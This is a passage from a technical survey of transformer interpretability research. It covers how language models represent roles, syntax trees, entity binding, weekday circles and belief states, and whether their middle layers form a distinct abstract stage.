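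The table gives results for a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters. Loss measures how badly the model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Source of the value vectors | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Residual stream in every layer, as usual | 0.854 |
| Token embedding in the last four layers | 0.845 |
| Token embedding plus residual stream in the last four layers | 0.845 |
| First layer's value vectors reused in every layer | 0.872 |

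The first layer's value vectors also depend only on the token, so the last row shows that removing context from the values throughout the network makes the model worse. In the last third of the network, however, the model did slightly better without that context, and adding it back made no difference. The learned scale for the value vectors in the second and third rows can't explain the gain, because giving the ordinary model such a scale in its last four layers raised its loss to 0.858.

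In a larger model, with 780 million parameters, computing the values in the last third of the layers from the token embedding reduced the loss only from 0.722 to 0.719 and left the average score on 21 benchmarks almost unchanged. Using a separate table of learned value vectors, one per token for each of those layers, reduced the loss to 0.714. But the table also adds many parameters, so the larger gain may not be due to the absence of context.

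One explanation for these gains is that deep layers need the token's exact identity and can't easily recover it from the residual stream. If e stayed clearly readable in the stream, as the label picture requires, a deep layer could extract it with its ordinary value matrix, and a direct connection to the embedding should help very little. This explanation fits the probing results, but the gains are only indirect evidence for it. He and colleagues trained their models with the new connection from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what the deep layers of an ordinary model copy.

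It does limit which layers of these modified models can pass context-dependent information between tokens. In "Michael Jordan plays", a value vector that depends only on the token "Jordan" is the same for the athlete and the country, so it can't carry the fact that Jordan plays basketball. That fact has to reach "plays" in the first two thirds of the layers.

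## Can a sum of labels represent structure and quantity?

"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Let dog = (1, 0) and cat = (0, 1). The verb is the same in both, so we can ignore it. Adding the two nouns' vectors gives (1, 1) for both sentences, so the sum doesn't show who chased whom.

Adding a label for each role doesn't solve this. With one vector for "agent" (the chaser) and another for "patient" (the chased), the two sums are

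(dog + agent) + (cat + patient)

(cat + agent) + (dog + patient)

These sums are equal because the order of addition doesn't matter. The model can distinguish the sentences by writing the agent into one pair of coordinates and the patient into another. The first sentence then gives (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second (0, 1, 1, 0). In effect, the model multiplies each noun's vector by a matrix that depends on the noun's role, then adds the results.

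A transformer doesn't always need to do this, since "dog" and "cat" each have their own position and stream. The problem arises when a single position has to hold information about both, for example at the end of a question about the chase.

### Separate coordinates for separate roles

Attention heads can keep roles apart because each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrix, W_OV. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, work through this for small transformers that have attention but no MLP blocks. Suppose a head at position i attends entirely to position j. The stream at i becomes

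h_i = e_a + p_i + W_OV (e_b + p_j)

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the tokens at i and j, and p_i and p_j are their position vectors. If two heads copy the same token, it arrives in two different forms, one for each head's matrix. A second head may copy from a position that has itself received a copy. The stream then contains eight terms (four tokens and four positions), each rotated into its own subspace, and a later head can read any one of them with a suitable matrix.

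Musat and colleagues apply this to induction, the task of completing "a b … a" with "b". The first head copies each token to the position after it, so the position of "b" also holds "a", in the first head's subspace. At the final "a", the second head attends to the position with "a" in that subspace and copies the "b" there into a subspace that the output step reads. A model with two layers and one head in each was 77% accurate on tokens whose partners it could not have memorized. Keeping only the three components of the weights that carry out these steps left accuracy at 75%, while removing any one of the three reduced it to 5% or less.

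Musat and colleagues kept the subspaces in this model separate by fixing the heads' copying matrices in advance and making their outputs perpendicular. A full-sized model doesn't have room to separate every possible chain of copies, which takes (H + 1)^L subspaces for L layers with H heads each. That is 4 for the toy model but more than 20 trillion for the smallest GPT-2, whose stream has 768 dimensions. Most of these subspaces therefore have to overlap in a real model.

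Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found something similar in transformers that learned all their weights. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. After "cup pen pen hat key", the answer is "key", because the first three tokens follow the pattern ABB. After "cup pen cup hat key", the pattern is ABA and the answer is "hat". In the early layers, the vector at the last position seems to hold "hat" in a subspace for A and "key" in a subspace for B. Later layers rotate these subspaces or leave them unchanged, depending on the pattern, so that the right token ends up where the output step reads it. Probes trained on one pattern and tested on the other support this. They identify the token's role in the first five layers and the answer in the last five.

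Li and Webb also intervened at the third token by subtracting the average vector for one rule and adding the average for the other. In models trained on a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens, this switched nearly all the answers to those of the other rule. With a vocabulary of 50, it switched none, measured soon after the model had learned the task. The intervention shows that the models use an abstract representation of the rule, but it doesn't test the role subspaces, which are supported only by probes and plots. A network with no attention responded just as strongly to the intervention, so attention heads aren't the only way to learn such rules.

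Role subspaces still fit the formula for the label picture if we allow a separate label for every combination of word and role, such as "dog as agent" and "dog as patient". But "dog" would then have a different vector for each role, and a model with 50,000 words and ten roles would need 500,000 labels. One set of word vectors and a matrix for each role is a more compact description.

### A syntax tree as a set of distances

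A sentence's grammatical tree is a harder case because it involves all the words at once. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" comes right before "was", but the chef was out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses this example to explain a method for looking for such trees in a model's vectors.

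The method is the tree probe that came up earlier, from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They fit a matrix B on sentences that linguists have parsed, so that the squared distance between two words' vectors,

d(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

comes close to the number of steps between the words in the tree. The same B has to work for every sentence. To recover a tree for a new sentence, they connect all the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance.

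The probe recovered 82.5% of the links in the linguists' trees from layer 15 of BERT-large, and 77.0% from ELMo's first layer. Linking each word to the next would get 48.9% right. A probe on ELMo's word representations passed through an untrained layer got 59.8%, so the probe can't simply learn to parse from any vectors that carry information about neighbouring words. Hewitt and Manning found that 64 to 128 dimensions were enough, though BERT-large's vectors have 1,024.

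Squared distance matters because ordinary distance cannot reproduce the number of steps between words in some trees. If three words are each attached to a central word, they are one step from it and two steps from one another. Ordinary distances cannot match this, because the central word would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair. Squared distances can match it if the central word is at zero and the other three have perpendicular vectors of length one, since the squared distance between any two of them is then 1 + 1 = 2. The same method works for any tree if each link has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and a word's vector is the sum of the link vectors on its path from the root. The squared distance between two words is then the number of links that are on one path but not the other.

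So a sum of directions can represent a tree exactly. But each direction means something like "belongs to this branch of this sentence", not "is this kind of word". We can learn little from a word's direction until we compare it with the other words, whereas a grammatical label such as "noun" should be readable from one word at a time.

Distances also don't show which noun is the subject and which is the object. In both sentences about the dog and the cat, the two nouns are one step from "chased" and two steps from each other, so a perfect structural probe would give the same distances for both. Hewitt and Manning's second probe, which uses a vector's squared length to recover a word's depth in the tree, doesn't help either, since both nouns are at the same depth. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduces a "polar probe" that uses both the length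 and the direction of the difference between two words' vectors. The length shows whether the words are linked, and the direction shows the type of link, such as subject or object. The direction is therefore something like a fixed label, but for a pair of words rather than a single word.

Hewitt and Manning did not intervene on the distances, so their result doesn't show that BERT uses them. It is also unclear how much of the result comes from training the probe. In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) build trees without training on parsed sentences, by linking each token to the earlier token whose vector is nearest. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they counted how often connected groups of four tokens in these trees are also neighbours in the text. The share rises until about the middle of the network and then falls, and it is lower when the tokens are in random order. The models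 therefore give nearby tokens vectors that are close together, in a way that depends on natural word order. But Sakajo and colleagues don't compare their trees with linguists' trees, and vectors can be close for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### Which city does Bob live in?

Suppose a text puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Labelling the tokens "person" and "country" isn't enough, because both people and both countries would get the same labels. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add a second kind of vector, which they call a binding ID. For the k-th pair, the vectors are approximately

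person: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

country: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where f_E(e) and f_A(a) depend on the name and the country, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) depend only on the pair's number. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose binding ID matches his.

If these IDs are simply added, it should be possible to swap them. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over 500 texts, then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's.

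| Intervention | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length, added to the countries | 98% | 100% |

Swapping both restores the right answers because the IDs match again. This is good evidence that the model uses the match and that the interventions don't just damage the vectors. The IDs also carry over between tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, the model's own IDs gave 88% accuracy, IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt describe one question-answering task in which the model uses a different mechanism.

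A binding ID is a fixed vector that the model adds to a token's vector, so it has the form of a label. Unlike "verb" or "financial institution", it has no meaning of its own and works only because another token has a matching one. The tokens must also keep separate positions. If a model added all four vectors together at a single position, the total would be the same whichever person was paired with which country, as with the agent and patient labels.

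Later work found that binding IDs mostly record the order of mention, and that this becomes unreliable in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, using pairs of texts that separate three ways of finding an answer. For example:

- Text 1: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
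- Text 2: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the vector at the last position of text 2 and patched it into text 1, just before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector means "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

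With 20 pairs in the text, order explained nearly all the answers when the question was about the first or last pair, but only about 20% for pairs in the middle. For those pairs, the language models relied more on the other two methods or chose a pair close to the right one. A model combining all three methods matched the language models' predictions with 95% agreement. This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the tokens' position codes has little effect on binding, because the order of the pairs is already part of the vectors by then and changing the position codes doesn't change it.

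When each person has several attributes, one number isn't enough to identify a fact. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts such as one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. At layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, two directions place the attributes on a grid, with one axis for the order of the people and the other for the order of the relations. Berlin is in cell (2, 2) because it belongs to the second person and the second relation. Moving a vector along one axis lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the grid also reduced accuracy much more than disturbing random directions.

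The grid still consists of two directions, but each direction now holds a number, whereas in the label picture a property is either present or absent. These numbers may also change as a text goes on. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies texts in which boxes exchange their contents. According to the paper, the model updates the binding ID of the relevant box and uses the new ID to look up the object, without rebuilding a representation of where everything is.

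### Days in a circle

Quantities raise a different problem. If a model gave each weekday its own perpendicular label, Monday would be as far from Tuesday as from Friday, and the labels would not show the order of the days. If it put them in order along one direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. A circle avoids both problems. Day k can have the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

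so that each day is next to the days before and after it, and moving two days forward is a rotation by about 103 degrees.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They searched for what they call irreducible features, which need more than one dimension. A feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into two independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog. A circle can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other.

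Grouping SAE features that point in similar directions revealed the circles. A plain SAE tends to hide a circle because describing a point on it with two directions would require both features to be active every time. The penalty on active features discourages that, so the SAE learns many features that each cover a small part of the circle. These features look like separate labels even if the model has one two-dimensional feature.

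Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. They conclude that the models use the circles in these calculations.

After an earlier version of their paper started a debate about the word "linear", they agreed that a circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Their revised formula for the stream is

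h = V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + …

where each f_i is now a short list of numbers, not a single strength, and each V_i is a matrix with a column for each number. This keeps the idea of a sum of a few features. But knowing which directions a feature uses is no longer enough to interpret it, because the shape within those directions also matters.

It is less clear whether the model uses the whole circle or only seven points on it. Engels and colleagues reported that words such as "early" and "late" shift a weekday's vector towards the day before or after, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved a weekday's vector around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. Later layers and the output changed little near each day and mostly in the gaps between days.

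They then gave the model sentences with 22 different clock times for each day. The time moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. In "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the vector halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted. An equally large change along a direction that separates early from late times moved the prediction by one to two hours. So Llama represents the time of day, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the circle of weekdays.

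These results make the weekdays look more like seven labels than Engels and colleagues suggested, though the labels' arrangement still shows the order of the days. The steps could partly reflect the words the model can produce, since there are only seven weekday names. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed those names from the output, and the pattern weakened but remained.

A character count can take many more values than a weekday. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can continue text with lines of a fixed width even though it reads tokens, not characters. They found that the number of characters so far in a line corresponds to a position along a curve in a few dimensions, and supported this with interventions. SAE features cover successive stretches of the curve, as they do with the circle of weekdays. Attention heads rotate the curve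 to compare the current count with the width of the line.

If the counts lie on a suitable curve, an attention head can give its highest score to any chosen count. The head scores each position with a dot product, so if the counts lay along a straight line, the score could only rise or fall from one end to the other. The head could then pick out the highest or lowest count but never one in the middle.

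### Beliefs in a triangle

Models may also need to represent degrees of uncertainty. Suppose a source is always in one of three hidden states, and each state has its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. Someone who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can hold a belief (p_1, p_2, p_3) about which state the source is in. The three numbers add up to one, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle. The corners are the beliefs that are certain of one state.

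Each token changes the belief. If the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the next token is twice as likely in the first state as in either of the others, the belief becomes (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), before accounting for any change in the source's state. Each token therefore moves the points of the triangle differently. When these moves shrink the triangle, repeating them can produce a fractal, a figure that contains smaller copies of itself.

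In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the tokens from such a source, but not on the source's states. They predicted a fractal and then found it in the model's vectors, which is why Engels and colleagues describe the result as a clear example of a feature that needs several dimensions.

This figure is also easy to write as a sum of directions:

h = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + p_3 v_3

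Here v_1, v_2 and v_3 stand for the three states, much like labels with weights. However, all three are usually active at once, whereas the label picture allows only a few active labels out of many. The weights also can't vary independently, because they add up to one. The weights describe the source that produced the text and what it is likely to produce next, so they aren't labels for the token at that position.

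Ordinary text has no known list of hidden states to check a model's beliefs against, so the experiment is hard to repeat on a large language model. Some evidence suggests that language models represent uncertainty between specific options differently. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and found that changing the degree of uncertainty mostly moved the vector towards or away from the centre of the circle, along the line for one day. The vector didn't move steadily from Monday to Tuesday, as it would if the model represented its belief as a point between the two.

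## Do the middle layers form a stage of their own?

If layers only add labels to a token's vector, the vector should change gradually with depth. If they move it into an abstract space, the arrangement of the vectors or the function of the layers might change at a particular depth. Neither prediction is strict, because layers could add labels in batches or move vectors into an abstract space gradually. Researchers have found several signs of distinct stages, but the arrangement of vectors can change without a change in what they represent.

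### How many dimensions do the vectors fill?

A circle of weekdays takes up two dimensions of the stream, but its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the angle, specifies any point on it. The intrinsic dimension of a collection of vectors is roughly the number of independent ways to move from one vector to others nearby, however many entries each vector has.

Distances between neighbouring points give an estimate of how many dimensions the points fill. If they fill d dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. To include twice as many neighbours, r must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

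Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used an estimator that works this way. For each vector, they divided the distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour by the distance to its k-th nearest. They then found the value of d that makes these ratios most probable. With k = 1 and N vectors, the answer has a simple form:

d = N / (ln μ_1 + ln μ_2 + … + ln μ_N)

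Here μ_i is the ratio for vector i. If the logarithms average 0.05, the estimate is 20. Distances to very close neighbours mostly reflect noise, and the curvature of the whole shape distorts distances to far ones. The researchers therefore tried a range of values for k and chose one where the estimate was stable.

They studied five models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and kept only the vector at the last token of each sequence. The estimated dimension was in the tens at every layer. In four of the models, it rose to a peak that started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five also had a second, usually smaller peak near the end.

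The first peak seems to reflect something models learn about language. It was absent from an untrained Pythia model and grew during training. When the texts' tokens were shuffled, the dimension stayed low throughout the network.

Cheng and colleagues call the peak an abstraction phase partly because two texts that are nearest neighbours there tend to be far apart at the first layer, where the vector holds little more than the last token. They also cite probes, which get worse at this depth at recovering the text's length and the particular words in it. Probes for three less superficial properties reach or approach their best accuracy there: whether the word order is correct, whether a word is out of place, and whether two events come in a plausible order.

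The same holds for transfer to other tasks. Linear classifiers that detect sentiment in film reviews or toxicity in comments improve until the peak and then level off.

The evidence of a change in content comes from the probes. The dimension counts how many ways the vectors vary, and adding random noise to each vector would raise it too. The probes also stay accurate on the less superficial properties after the dimension has fallen, so vectors can hold this information without forming a high-dimensional collection. The best evidence that the rise in dimension and the change in content are linked comes from OPT, where the dimension peaks late and the probes also improve late. Cheng and colleagues did not test how changing the dimension affects the model, and they say that future work should.

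They also found that models with an earlier peak predict text better (rank correlation 0.65). But the 15 data points come from only five models, so other differences between the models could explain the correlation. An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues, mostly of image and protein transformers, found the most meaningful vectors in the low-dimensional valley after the first peak. Cheng and colleagues think differences in method may explain the disagreement, since the earlier study averaged each sequence's vectors and used a different kind of classifier.

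### Better sentence vectors from the middle

Programs that search or sort texts often represent each text by a single vector, which developers usually take from a model's last layer. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. A smaller earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), had found gains of at least 2% in three models.

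Middle layers can easily outperform the last layer, since the last layer's vector only has to predict the next token. The comparison with image models supports this explanation. Four image transformers with other training goals kept improving up to their last layer. A fifth, which learned to predict the next patch of an image, performed best in its middle layers, as the language models did.

The result fits both views, because a vector with many useful labels would also work better before the model converts it into a prediction. A high average score also doesn't mean that a layer's vectors are unaffected by wording. Rizwan and colleagues found that shared words distort comparisons between sentences most near the middle of the network.

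### A valley caused by one token

Skean and colleagues also found that the vectors within a text become less varied in the middle layers of GPT-style models, which seems to contradict the peak in dimension. They put the vectors of all the tokens in a text into a matrix with singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, and calculated

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j, where p_j = σ_j² / Σ_i σ_i²

This entropy is high if the vectors spread over many directions and low if a few directions dominate. It fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia but stayed high in BERT. Skean and colleagues suggest that GPT-style models filter out unneeded detail in the middle layers.

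Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a less interesting cause. In the middle layers, the vector at the first position of a text, usually a special start marker, can become 1,000 or more times as long as the others. Let M be its squared length and R the sum of the other squared lengths. They proved that

σ_1² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. In a text of 100 tokens where the first vector has length 1,000 and the others length 1, M is 1,000,000 and R is 99. One direction then accounts for at least 99.99% of the total, so the entropy is close to zero whatever the other 99 vectors contain.

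They tested this on Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP block adds at the first position. The entropy then stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models the long vector develops in several steps, and the valley disappeared only when they blocked every step.

The fall in entropy is therefore a change in geometry, not evidence of abstraction. It also doesn't contradict the peak in dimension, because Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many texts and left out the first token.

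The long vector coincides with a change in what the layers do. Most attention heads start to attend mainly to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of their layers, mix little from there to about 85%, and then refine the prediction. But models may not need such a pronounced middle phase, since *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports that some modified attention designs have a shallower valley and perform better.

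### Deleting and swapping layers

Another way to look for stages is to remove or reorder layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Changes to the earliest and last layers did most of the damage, and deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions. An earlier test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also found that only the first layer was crucial.

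Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. If the layers add F and G to the stream, the normal order gives

h + F(h) + G(h + F(h))

and the swapped order gives

h + G(h) + F(h + G(h))

These are nearly equal if neither layer's output depends much on what the other has just added. That would be true of two layers that add unrelated labels, so the robustness of the middle layers fits the label picture at least as well as the abstract-space picture. The robustness does show that neighbouring middle layers can process each other's input, while no other layer can do what the first layer does.

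Lad and colleagues combine these results with other measurements, on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to propose four stages.

| Stage | Proposed job | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | A probe for word senses is most accurate in the middle layers, while the logit lens gives no confident prediction |
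| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Rule out unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber the promoting ones in the last few layers |

The first stage matches the fusion of word pieces in early layers. To test the third, the researchers trained probes on up to 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of promoting neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. To test the fourth, the researchers ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network made the predictions more confident.

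Most of this evidence concerns how close the model is to a prediction. Only the word-sense probe tests for meaning. It checks whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. A vector with a "financial institution" label would pass that test, so the probe doesn't show that the second stage contains anything more abstract than labels. Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that tokens may follow different paths.

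### Three phases on the way to the next token

Lombardo and colleagues looked for stages with the adjusted form of the logit lens:

softmax(W_U norm(h_l + A_l h_l + b_l))

They trained the matrix A_l and the vector b_l separately for each layer of eight models, from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they found the k directions in the stream to which A_l applies its strongest corrections. They then compared these directions with those of the next layer:

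similarity = (cos θ_1 + cos θ_2 + … + cos θ_k) / k

Here θ are the angles between the two sets of directions. A similarity of 1 means the two sets span the same subspace, and 0 means the subspaces are perpendicular.

In all eight models, the similarity rises, stays roughly level and then falls. On average, these three phases take up 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers.

In the first phase, the vectors spread over more dimensions, and the share of positions where the lens's top prediction matches the model's final one rises from 20% to 35%. In the second, the number of dimensions is fairly stable, and the match rises to about 56%. In the third, the layers' outputs become up to ten times as large and concentrate in fewer directions, and the plain logit lens starts to work. Deeper models have a longer second phase, but the first and third hardly grow. Lombardo and colleagues infer that extra layers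 mostly help a model choose between candidates it already has.

It is less clear whether the boundaries are real. The procedure finds one turning point in each half of the similarity curve, so it would divide even a smooth hump into three phases. The lens's accuracy rises continuously, with no jump at either boundary. A_l is also only a correction, so predictive information that already lies in the coordinates the output step uses has no effect on it. The directions that Lombardo and colleagues track are therefore those where the middle layers differ most from the last layer, and these may not carry most of the predictive information.

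They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they did not test for meaning. The phases describe how a prediction takes shape. (The Jacobian lens also suggests boundaries between groups of layers, on different grounds.)

### Can gradual change add up to a stage?

Some measurements suggest that the stream changes smoothly. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the stream at the last token of 1,000 texts in Llama 3.1 8B, before every attention and MLP block. For most entries of the vector, the values at one step were strongly correlated with those at the next. The correlation was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and increased with depth.

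Successive layers should correlate strongly, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. Small additions can still add up to a large change. If each layer adds a vector unrelated to the stream and half its size, the correlation between successive layers is 1/√1.25, or 0.89, but the correlation with the starting point falls to 0.33 after ten layers. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that a measure of statistical dependence that includes nonlinear relations dropped sharply in the early layers, which they interpret as a fundamental transformation of the information.

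Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured how straight a token's path through the layers is in 38 models. They scaled every step to length 1 and divided the number of steps by the distance between the start and end of the path, so a straight path scores 1. Trained models averaged about 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. Before scaling, the steps grew roughly exponentially with depth.

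So training makes the path straighter, but not very straight. In a 32-layer model, a score of 4.25 means that 32 steps move the vector as far as 7.5 steps in a straight line would. If every step were perpendicular to all the others, the 32 steps would move it as far as 5.7 straight ones. The layers could therefore still be adding a lot of new information, but neither study tested what that information is.

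### Does the second half compute anything new?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the clearest sign of a change in function. The paper studies the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school-level maths problems, and repeats the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models.

They first measured how much each layer changes the stream. The size of a layer's output relative to the stream is fairly constant in the first half, drops sharply around the middle, and recovers only in the last few layers. The output's direction also changes around the middle. Through much of the first half, it points slightly against the stream, so the layer removes some of what is there. Layers in the second half mostly strengthen what is there.

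If layers only added new labels, their outputs should be close to perpendicular to the stream at every depth. The removal is therefore only weak evidence against a simple version of the label picture, because an output that points against the stream might just shrink the whole vector. Lombardo and colleagues also found that outputs are nearly perpendicular to the stream throughout the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models.

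Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed:

change = |new output − old output| / |old output|

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on the layers after it, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but still affected the model's prediction. A second version of the test skipped the layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect at later ones. In that version, skipping a layer in the second half made almost no difference, except for some layers near the very top.

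So in this model, the information that later tokens need from earlier ones is mostly computed by the middle of the network. An experiment with value vectors by He and colleagues is consistent with this, since their models did slightly better when the last third of the layers copied no context from other positions. Logit lens predictions also start to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current position.

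This is good evidence of two stages, because it comes from changing the model and observing the effect. It doesn't show that the reusable results of the first half are abstract. They could be a set of labels, a representation of the whole problem, or both.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, call a similar process "guess-then-refine". The top predictions they read from early layers are mostly very common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. But common tokens are also the safest guess when a vector contains little readable information about what comes next, so the early guesses may play no part in the model's own computation. They also found that when the answer to a factual question has several tokens, the first takes more layers to settle than the rest.

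Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems need more of the later layers, either in maths problems of increasing difficulty or in questions that require several facts in sequence. They also trained linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to do similar work in smaller steps.

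This doesn't quite agree with Lombardo and colleagues, who found that extra depth goes almost entirely to the middle phase. If every part of the computation stretched in proportion, the first and last phases would grow too. The two studies measured different things, which *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) identifies as a common problem in this field. That may also explain why they place the end of the middle stage so differently. Several studies put its start around a fifth of the way through the network, but estimates of its end range from about half the depth to 85%.

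## Do different wordings and languages meet in one space?

Most evidence for a middle stage concerns how the vectors are arranged or which layers a model can work without. To test whether the middle layers represent meaning independently of the words used, researchers give a model the same content in two forms, such as a sentence and its translation, and compare or swap the vectors.

### Two wordings of one sentence

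The simplest case is two texts in the same language that paraphrase each other. Under the semantic hub hypothesis, they should have nearly the same vector. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) adds the requirement that texts with different meanings have clearly different vectors, because a layer that gave every text the same vector would meet the first requirement.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that the vectors for paraphrases have low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones. For sentences that match in syntax, similarity hardly changes with depth. The paper also averages a sentence's vectors across several translations, which gives a vector t, and deletes the part of the original vector that lies along t. This greatly reduces the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the central layers. What two wordings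 have in common there therefore seems to be largely what translations have in common. (This inference fails if t also contains something that all sentences share, like the extra coordinate in the toy model of "bank" and "banque".)

Rizwan and colleagues found that, near the middle of the network, a sentence was often represented more like a near-copy with a different meaning than like its paraphrase. This is consistent with paraphrases becoming more alike, because sentences that share most of their words can remain even more alike. Such a layer would give paraphrases similar vectors but fail to separate similarly worded sentences with different meanings.

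A model's answers also show that paraphrases don't end up with identical vectors. In an example from *Hallucination-R1* (2026), the right answer is "Greek", but two rewordings of the question lead the model to answer "film" and "English". Under the logit lens, the differences between the wordings are small in the early and middle layers and grow in the later ones. The paper attributes the errors to a late change in which answer the model ranks highest. But the logit lens often recovers little information from the middle layers, so the cause could lie earlier.

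The effect of an instruction seems to depend less on its wording. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fits a transformation that describes how a question such as "What emotion does this text express?" changes Llama 3 8B's vectors for a text. The same transformation works almost as well for three rewordings of the question, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, a model that also accepts images, a question about artistic style gives a similar result only in the deeper layers, so the depth at which wording stops mattering is not the same for every model and task. (Even between different models, vectors for paraphrases match better than vectors for scrambled sentences from the early layers on, according to *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026).)

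### Translations, sums and pictures

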